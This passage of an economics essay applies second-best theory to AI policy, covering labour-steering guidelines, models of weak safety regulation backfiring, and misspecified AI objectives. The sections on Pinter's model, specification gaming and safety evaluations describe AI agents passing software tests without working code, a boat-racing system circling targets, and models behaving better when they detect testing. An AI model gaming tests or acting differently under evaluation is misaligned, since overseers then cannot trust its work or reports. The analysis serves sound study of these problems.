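Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) turn this approach into a formal procedure. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Korinek and Daron Acemoglu sat on the steering committee for the guidelines. After learning the principles, an organisation checks its system against 10 signals of opportunity, such as creating new paid tasks, and 18 signals of risk, such as eliminating a job's core tasks or enabling detailed monitoring of workers. It records who gains and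 who loses, then repeats the exercise for suppliers, customers and competitors. The last step is to adopt recommended practices, 15 for developers and 17 for organisations that use AI. The practices for developers include disclosing severe risks to the labour market, involving affected workers in design, and building systems that complement workers, especially low-paid ones.

The guidelines count a system as good for a group if it raises demand for that group's labour, and they leave redistribution out of scope. This resembles the early model without transfers. But unlike Korinek and Stiglitz's planner, who weighs one group's gains against another's losses, the guidelines reject "net benefit" and call for a plan to mitigate every risk. This protects people whose losses would otherwise be offset by other people's gains. It also makes the guidelines less useful for choosing between two systems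 that each hurt somebody, which is the choice a steering policy has to make. An assessor must mark a signal as present unless its likelihood is zero, so I expect most workplace systems to have a long list of risks.

### What is known of uptake

Most of the evidence that the guidelines had been taken up by 2026 comes from Partnership on AI itself. Its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* says that the US Department of Labor used the guidelines as a "north star" for its 2024 principles on job quality. *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI Everyone Benefits*, also from Partnership on AI, introduces two case studies of companies that draw on employees' views when they adopt AI. In *Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose and Partners Lead Cross-Sector Collaboration*, the business group CECP announced a tool, based partly on the guidelines, that companies can use to check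 how well they listen to staff.

Leading developers have also used other work by Partnership on AI. The organisation reports that OpenAI cited its interviews with frontline workers in the documentation for GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind followed its advice on the treatment of data workers when developing Gemini 1.0. In the guidelines document, a member of OpenAI's policy staff welcomes the guidelines as an important step. None of these examples shows a developer dropping or redesigning a product because of its effect on demand for labour, which steering would require.

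### Can anyone predict the effects in time?

Steering works best before a technology exists, when its effects are hardest to predict. Klinova and Korinek acknowledge that indirect effects are very uncertain, especially for basic research that could lead to many different products. A Partnership on AI staff member, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says that robust methods for telling AI that complements labour from AI that saves it are "hard to come by". General-purpose models make this harder because the same language model could both assist call-centre staff and replace them. Korinek and Stiglitz list software that informs such staff about callers as an aid to labour, while Klinova and Korinek expect chatbots to replace them.

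Korinek and Stiglitz reply that we often have some idea of who will gain and lose, and that innovators may know more than policymakers. They also suggest that governments commit in advance to taxing or subsidizing innovations once their effects are clear. Officials then don't need to forecast those effects, but innovators still have to guess how their work will turn out and trust a future government to keep the promise. For general-purpose AI, steering particular uses seems more practical than steering the underlying research.

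### Is steering politically easier than redistribution?

Korinek and Stiglitz argue for steering partly because voters may not sustain the very large transfers that mass displacement would require. But steering also takes income from the owners of capital. In the robot example with 50 per cent leakage, the best tax cuts their income from 0.593 to 0.412. If these owners are powerful enough to block transfers, they may also be able to block the tax. The case for steering depends on transfers being much harder to achieve than the tax, which the model assumes but does not explain.

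There are two reasons to think steering is easier than redistribution. Owners of capital who expect to lose either way should prefer the robot tax when leakage is high, as the example shows. Many people also value a job for the identity and social contact it provides, and may support policies that protect wages more readily than policies that replace them. Neither reason shows that steering is easier in general. Voluntary steering does not need a political majority, but a developer that declines to build a profitable labour-saving product may leave the market to a competitor.

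### Lipsey's evolutionary objection

Richard Lipsey's later work on technology raises the more basic problem that no one can identify the best allocation of research, so there is no baseline from which to measure distortions. He sees the economy as an evolving system in which firms choose research projects without knowing the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, and today's inventions determine which inventions become possible tomorrow. Some apparent distortions are also useful. For example, a successful innovator's temporary monopoly profits count as a distortion in a static model, but they are a large part of why firms innovate.

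This is a serious problem for the tax formula, which compares known technologies at a single moment and so leaves out their effects on later innovation. In the earlier example, automating fewer tasks cost 2.1 per cent of output. If it also slowed growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, the loss from slower growth would exceed that within about eleven years. The error could also go the other way, if technologies that complement workers turned out to have more productive successors.

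The objection is weaker against steering in general. Lipsey himself supported active technology policy, provided that it was specific to its context and that governments could change course as they learned. If there is no identifiable optimum, there is also no reason to presume that the market's direction is right. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, offers suggestive evidence that markets misdirect innovation substantially in health care, energy and industrial automation, so a policy that considered only wages would itself be piecemeal. Lipsey's objection applies less to Klinova and Korinek's seven questions than to the tax formula, because answering them only requires identifying the likely side effects of a particular product, which is consistent with his advice to economists.

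## Partial AI regulation and piecemeal alignment fixes, 2018 to 2026

Taxes change what AI costs to build and use. Governments can also require AI products to be safe, but several firms usually work on a product before anyone buys it, so lawmakers have to choose which firms to regulate. Partial regulation covers some, but not all, of the firms, countries or stages of development that affect a risk. A safety rule backfires if it leaves the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

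### Rules for one firm in the chain

A company that makes software for summarising doctors' notes will probably adapt a large developer's general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this arrangement as a game. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, the developer decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist firm then decides how much to add. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

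For example, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each firm stops at 0.5, because any more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is 1.0.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.9. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the developer build in no safety and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.9. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit. Safety falls to 0.9, and the developer collects half the revenue at no cost.

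| Minimum safety levels | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 for the specialist only | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the developer only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the final product | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

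Without a rule, any safety the developer adds makes the final product safer, because the specialist adds 0.5 regardless. With the floor of 0.9, the developer's first 0.4 only replaces safety that the specialist would otherwise have to supply, so the developer gains nothing from it.

Any safety floor between 0.75 and 1.0 that binds only the specialist backfires in this example. A floor of 1.2 doesn't, because the specialist would quit if it had to supply all of that safety, so the developer contributes just enough to keep it in business and takes all the profit. Binding both firms can also backfire. With floors of 0.2 for the developer and 0.9 for the final product, the developer adds only 0.2 and safety falls to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues point out in a later version of the paper that a rule binding only the developer never backfires in the model.

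The last row of the table is better for everyone because each firm receives only half the revenue that its own safety work brings in, so both do too little of it. Each would do more if it were sure that the other would too, and the two floors guarantee this. In this example, the floors that maximise the firms' joint profit are 1.0 and 2.0, which would double the unregulated level of safety. This might explain why some firms ask for regulation.

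Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The danger is greater when the developer has the larger share. In this example, any floor from about 0.63 to 1.0 backfires if the developer takes three quarters of the revenue, but only floors above about 0.88 do if it takes one quarter. In the later version, firms can invest in performance as well as safety, and backfiring occurs in all quadratic games where the market already rewards some investment in both, unless the two interfere too strongly.

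That condition matters because the developer can withdraw safety only if it was already supplying some. Customers will pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they may pay little to reduce a risk that falls mostly on strangers. For that kind of risk, a weak rule has less voluntary effort to displace. In the model, specialists can only add safety, but in practice adapting an AI system can damage its safeguards.

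Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, is "not a measure of any existing law". The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts duties on both model providers and the companies that build on them, but nobody has shown whether those duties are strict enough to avoid the range where rules backfire.

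Laufer and colleagues prove their results from the game itself, without using the theorem of the second best. Their results resemble the theorem in that correcting one part of a system can make the whole worse. But a floor of 0.9 does not meet any first-best condition, since even the firms' joint profit is highest at 2.0. The harm comes from one firm's strategic response to a rule on another.

### When the work can move elsewhere

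Competing developers can also undo a partial measure even if they do no business with each other. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that cautious labs adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them. It also assumes that more capable labs progress faster, so a reckless lab that takes the lead tends to extend it.

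This argument holds only if safety methods slow labs down. Some probably don't, because customers want models that follow instructions reliably, and even a reckless lab would adopt a method that made them do so in order to sell more. Where a method does slow labs down, the argument supports making it compulsory for every lab, since the post's objection is that safety research is optional without regulation.

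Similar reasoning applies to countries. Suppose an AI project creates 2 units of risk if it is based at home and 4 if it is based abroad, and a new domestic rule cuts the risk at home to 1. If a quarter of the domestic projects move abroad, average risk falls from 2 to 1.75. If half of them move, it rises to 2.5. The rule increases total risk once more than a third leave. But if projects abroad created no more than 2 units of risk each, the rule could not increase total risk even if every project left.

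So the objection holds only if foreign developers are more dangerous than domestic ones were *before* the rule, and if enough of the work moves abroad. It also depends on what the rule covers. A developer can avoid a rule on domestic training by training its models elsewhere, but it can avoid a rule on domestic sales only by giving up the market.

Events in 2026 show that users have alternatives to restricted models, but not how much work would move to them. In June the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. Within weeks, according to Fast Company Middle East, China's Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot might well have released it even without the American restriction.

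*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that regulation will almost certainly be misdirected and will reduce effective safety work. The post supports this with invented stories, which it presents as archetypes rather than predictions. Such stories are useful for checking a bill, but not for estimating how often regulation goes wrong.

Several replies defend weak rules as a step towards something better. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and expects light rules to do little against extinction risk directly. But to enforce a ban, a government has to know who can build advanced systems, and monitoring requirements would let it find out. Published tests and whistleblower protection would also make it harder for companies to hide alarming behaviour.

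Laufer and colleagues use "weak" differently, to describe a safety floor at or below the level that firms would reach anyway. Their result does not directly apply to a duty to report incidents, which sets no floor. Reporting rules can still fail in other ways. MichaelDickens suggests that a duty to publish and follow a safety framework might lead companies to write frameworks that commit them to nothing.

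Weak rules may also make stronger ones easier to pass, or they may let politicians say that they have already dealt with the problem. MichaelDickens looked for evidence and found it inconclusive. The most relevant study was a 1983 meta-analysis of whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, and its results were mixed. Because it studied individuals, it is also weak evidence about how legislatures behave.

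Rules can also spread abroad, because a company that has changed its product for a large market may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. EU rules often spread this way, so lawyers call it the Brussels effect. Safety work on the underlying model is more likely to spread than filters that a company can switch off country by country.

A government could instead try to slow foreign developers directly by restricting exports of AI chips. MichaelDickens favours this and dismisses the worry that other countries will respond by building their own chip industries, arguing that making things harder does not generally make them easier. That rule of thumb can fail in second-best problems. But MichaelDickens also observes that American AI companies mostly feel pressure from one another. If so, a national rule would cover their main rivals, and relocation would be less of a worry than the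 objection implies.

### AI agents that respond to prices

AI systems may themselves respond to a safety measure. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares about both its firm's profit and its score on an unauthorised task, such as passing software tests without producing software that works, so it diverts some of its capacity to that task. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income.

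Pinter's main illustration has two industries, software and consumer devices, and a final product that needs both. In the numerical example, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents about 0.25 per cent. Suppose the government puts a small charge on AI capacity and returns the money to households. The effect depends on which industry pays:

- A charge on software reduces the capacity available to the agents that divert most of it. Total diversion falls and welfare rises.
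- A charge on devices means that firms make fewer of them, so software becomes less scarce and its price falls. Useful software work then pays less, and software agents divert more. Total diversion rises and welfare falls.
- The same charge on both industries raises welfare, by about three quarters as much as the charge on software alone.

The harm from a charge on devices comes mainly from its effect on prices, not from the risk of disaster. About 94 per cent of the gain from slightly expanding the device industry comes from price changes that draw software agents back to useful work. Device makers don't take that work into account when they invest.

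Pinter varied the agents' rewards in 27 ways. Expanding device production raised welfare in 25 of them, and the uniform charge raised it in all 27. But the case for expanding device production disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices. In that case, producing more devices raises the price of software only a little, while higher wages make useful software work less profitable.

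This model is the closest of these models of AI regulation to Lipsey and Lancaster's problem. Because owners cannot directly control what their agents do, the right policy in one industry depends on how closely its product is linked to the other's. Pinter derives this result from the theory of constrained efficiency rather than from the 1956 theorem. Constrained efficiency concerns what a planner could improve while facing the same obstacles as the market.

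In the model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. If all firms verify more while their AI capacity stays the same, agents do more useful work and firms want more labour to go with it, which raises wages because the supply of labour is fixed. Useful AI work then earns less profit than each owner expected when taking wages as given, and agents go back to diverting some of the capacity verification had freed.

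Society loses because verification uses real resources and achieves less than each owner expected. The higher wages are not part of this loss, because workers receive them. If there were no risk of a common disaster, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. With that risk, more verification also makes disaster less likely, so the cut could raise or lower welfare.

In the model, more verification alone could raise or lower welfare, but moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises it. Firms then have less capacity but use it better, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and risk fall.

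All of this depends on agents that care about profit. An agent that cared only about its test score would ignore wages and prices, so neither mechanism would operate. No one has yet measured how much capacity real agents divert. Pinter asked language models to estimate plausible numbers for a simpler version with one industry.

### Objectives with something missing

Pinter takes the agent's unwanted goal as given. Alignment researchers also study how such goals arise, and one explanation is that designers omit some of what they want from the objective. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets without finishing the race.

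*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Because all the features compete for limited resources, the machine will take resources from any omitted feature for as long as doing so improves the included ones.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each gets a score, and total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20.

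Suppose the site starts with scores of 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. Its designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. At first the total rises to 20 as all four scores approach 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

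In this example the damage stops there, because the scores cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage has no limit if the omitted features can get bad enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction always ends in something impossible or undesirable. Their proof does not use the theorem of the second best, and the recommendation example shows why the two results are different. The harm in the example comes from the system driving the omitted features to zero. Revenue and engagement are still in the right proportion to each other at the bad outcome. Each feature's value and resource use are also separate from those of the others, which is the kind of case where first-best rules can still hold.

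One remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything outside its objective. That prevents the loss, but in the example it also prevents any gain, because diversity and well-being take up nearly all of the available attention. The remedy works better if people also keep changing the objective. They could first have the machine balance revenue against diversity, which takes both to 5, and then balance engagement against well-being, which takes those to 5 as well. The total reaches 20 even though the objective never includes more than two features. This requires that the designers can measure each feature when they add it to the objective, and the machine must not prevent them from making the change.

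*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares objectives for AI with employment and other contracts. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every situation, writing everything down is expensive, and courts can't verify some outcomes. Objectives for AI have gaps for similar reasons.

Economists have studied how rewarding a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that is not. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Its designers can reward speed precisely but consideration for other drivers only roughly, so they may do better by weakening the reward for speed.

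This argument comes from contract theory, but it is second-best reasoning in substance, because an obstacle in one place changes the best policy in another. As with Lipsey and Lancaster's complements and substitutes, the direction of that change depends on how the tasks are related. Weaker rewards help when the tasks compete for effort. But if practising for the test also taught pupils to solve problems, a stronger reward for test scores could improve both their scores and their problem-solving.

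The comparison with contracts also suggests a way to reduce the obstacle. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom fill the gap, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to consult law and custom too, so that designers depend less on a complete list.

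### Does the theorem apply to alignment?

The philosopher David Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that any field can use the theorem if its problems have the same mathematical form. His example is a society whose value is freedom times equality times security, with a limit on how much of all three it can have.

The article also shows that the theorem applies more narrowly than people tend to assume. In its example, the ideal society has freedom of 0.67 and equality and security of 0.76 each. If circumstances cap equality at 0.6, the best response is to raise security to 0.96 and leave freedom unchanged, and the ideal rule for balancing freedom against security still holds. The theorem applies when circumstances prevent the right balance between two values. If those values are freedom and security, for example, the ideal rule for balancing freedom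 against equality fails as well.

Many shortcomings in alignment look more like caps on what researchers can achieve. If researchers can make only part of a model's reasoning readable, they should adjust their other precautions to compensate, but the theorem gives them no reason to abandon the usual way of weighing those precautions against each other. Competition that forces every lab to spend too much on capabilities relative to safety would fit the theorem better.

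Daoust (2024) writes that the general conclusion of the second-best theorem is relevant to norms of belief, but that it is still unclear how the theorem's mathematical model applies to them. Schwarz suggests that if we describe outcomes by features that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable outcome may also be the one closest to the ideal. But most alignment measures, such as monitoring and safety tests, are valued for what they prevent rather than in themselves. Even on Schwarz's view, then, getting closer to a complete set of these measures would not necessarily bring a better outcome.

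The proof's three requirements, one of which is a definite objective, are not easy to meet in alignment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a person has a definite objective but cannot write it all down, which is compatible with the theorem. But people also disagree about what AI should do, and there may be no single objective to maximise.

The theory of the second best also requires a fault that nobody can fix, whereas most known faults in AI systems are unsolved but may still be fixable. In the earlier example of the polluting monopolist, either reform alone lowered welfare, but the two together raised it. A safety measure that does harm by itself might likewise be worth adopting if a complementary measure will follow soon.

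Finally, the fault has to interact with the proposed fix, which is often plausible. For example, MichaelDickens notes that safety evaluations give companies a target to optimise for, and that evaluations stop working when models can tell they are being tested. A company might then produce a model that behaves better in tests but no better elsewhere. The interaction could also help, if preparing for the tests led the company to find and correct real problems.

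Even where all three requirements hold, the theorem shows only that a fix *may* do harm. To argue that a particular fix does harm, a critic needs to know how the rest of the system will respond, either from a model as specific as Laufer's or Pinter's or from measurements of the behaviour the fix does not target.
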